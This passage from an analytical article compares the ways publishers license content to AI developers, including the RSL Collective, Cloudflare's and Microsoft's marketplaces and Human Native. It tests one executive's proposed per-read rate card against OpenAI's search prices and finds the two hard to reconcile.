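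About 1,500 media organisations have joined, including the Guardian, the Associated Press, People Inc. and Reddit, co-founder Doug Leeds told the Reuters Institute in 2026. The member publishers represent half of the content that leading models rely on, according to the summary of Kelly's interview with Leeds in *AI Content Licensing*. The summary gives no method for that figure, and outsiders can't check it without knowing what the models trained on.

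When Leeds spoke to the Reuters Institute, members were still reviewing the plan for the blanket licence. It was not yet active, and no developer was paying for it. Even if the licence succeeds, it might earn most members little. If developers paid $15 million a year and the Collective divided it equally, each of 1,500 members would get $10,000. Reddit and the Associated Press would surely want more than an equal share, which would leave less for everyone else.

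| | Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | Microsoft's marketplace | RSL Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is sold | Uses that the AI company reports | Individual uses of content | A blanket licence to members' content |
| Who sets the price | The AI company proposes a payment model | Undisclosed, but no single flat rate | The Collective, for all members together |
| Who counts the sales | The AI company | Probably Microsoft | Not yet clear |
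| First buyer | Ceramic.ai | Microsoft's Copilot | None so far |
| If an AI company does not pay | The owner can leave and block its crawler | It gets nothing through the marketplace | The owner can block it or sue |

A publisher can use more than one of these options. People Inc. sells through Microsoft's marketplace and belongs to RSL while keeping its direct licences with OpenAI and Meta. Small sites have less choice, because Microsoft began with major publishers. Cloudflare and RSL are both open to small sites in principle, but neither has yet shown that it can get them a worthwhile payment.

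### Whether the largest developers will buy this way

Scott Messer told Digiday that Human Native's niche was smaller AI developers. The little that is known about its customers, including the British start-up that bought its video licence, fits this description. ProRata, which builds AI search boxes for publishers' sites using only licensed content, fits it too. ProRata has agreements with more than 200 content partners and gives publishers half of its advertising revenue.

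But nearly all the large sums made public have come from OpenAI and Amazon. Digiday similarly observed that it had been hard to get most developers to pay, except the biggest, which have to consider their legal risk. So Messer seems right about who would use Human Native's marketplace, but wrong if he meant that only small developers pay for content. A publisher seeking serious money would still prefer one contract with Amazon to a hundred with start-ups.

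Whether David Buttle is right that the market "isn't really there" depends on what counts as a market. Four deals worth more than $90 million a year in total show that there is demand, but they are private contracts between a few very large companies. A smaller publisher can't look up the going rate, and nobody can tell how much of each payment is for articles and how much is for avoiding a lawsuit. If a market means a place where many buyers and sellers can see prices, which Human Native was meant to provide, then Buttle was right in January 2026, and there has been little evidence against his view since. He has an interest in such a market developing, as he now leads a project for a coalition of publishers that is trying to set common licensing standards.

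Roberts is more hopeful. He told a publishing conference that there was a boom in companies promising to sell publishers' content, "and not yet a boom in the money". Figures from his own company, People Inc., support this. OpenAI's $16 million a year comes to about $4 million a quarter, or 1.5% of the $269 million in digital revenue that People Inc. reported for the third quarter of 2025. The company's licensing revenue grew 24% in that quarter, but it credited part of the growth to Apple News+ and YouTube, so the increase doesn't measure what AI companies pay.

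Roberts argued that an AI "rate card" already exists, because OpenAI charges its customers $10 for 1,000 web searches, or $25 for premium ones. He then imagined AI systems reading a publisher's pages ten times as often as people do and paying $15 per 1,000 reads. A site with ten million human page views a month would get 100 million AI reads and earn $1.5 million. The trouble is that the two prices don't fit together very well:

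| Paid pages read per search | Content cost for 1,000 searches | Left from $10 | Left from $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | −$5 | $10 |
| 2 | $30 | −$20 | −$5 |
| 5 | $75 | −$65 | −$50 |

At the standard price, OpenAI would lose money on every search that read even one paid page, even before paying for computing. The premium price would cover one page but not two. OpenAI could afford the content if only one search in ten needed a paid page and the rest used free ones, since content would then cost $1.50 per 1,000 searches. But AI systems would then read far fewer of the publisher's pages than Roberts imagines. Developers could instead cover some of the cost from subscriptions or advertising, and they might do so for content that users would miss.

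Roberts also said that the demand from crawlers is large enough to amount to a market, since People Inc. blocks tens of millions of unauthorised attempts to crawl its sites every day. If crawler operators paid his rate for ten million of those attempts a day, the company would earn about $55 million a year, more than three times what OpenAI reportedly pays it. However, as with Pay Per Crawl, many of them would probably stop crawling if they had to pay.

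Roberts wants publishers to sell AI developers something better than crawling, such as clean, well-organised text with the rights already cleared. He doesn't think publishers can simply add a "tax" to AI systems and expect developers to pay it. OpenAI's payments to Cloudflare for notice of changed pages suggest this can work even with the largest developers. But how much developers will pay for convenience depends on how much it saves them, and crawling is cheap. To earn more from ordinary web pages, publishers probably need a court to rule that OpenAI and its rivals can't use those pages in answers without permission.
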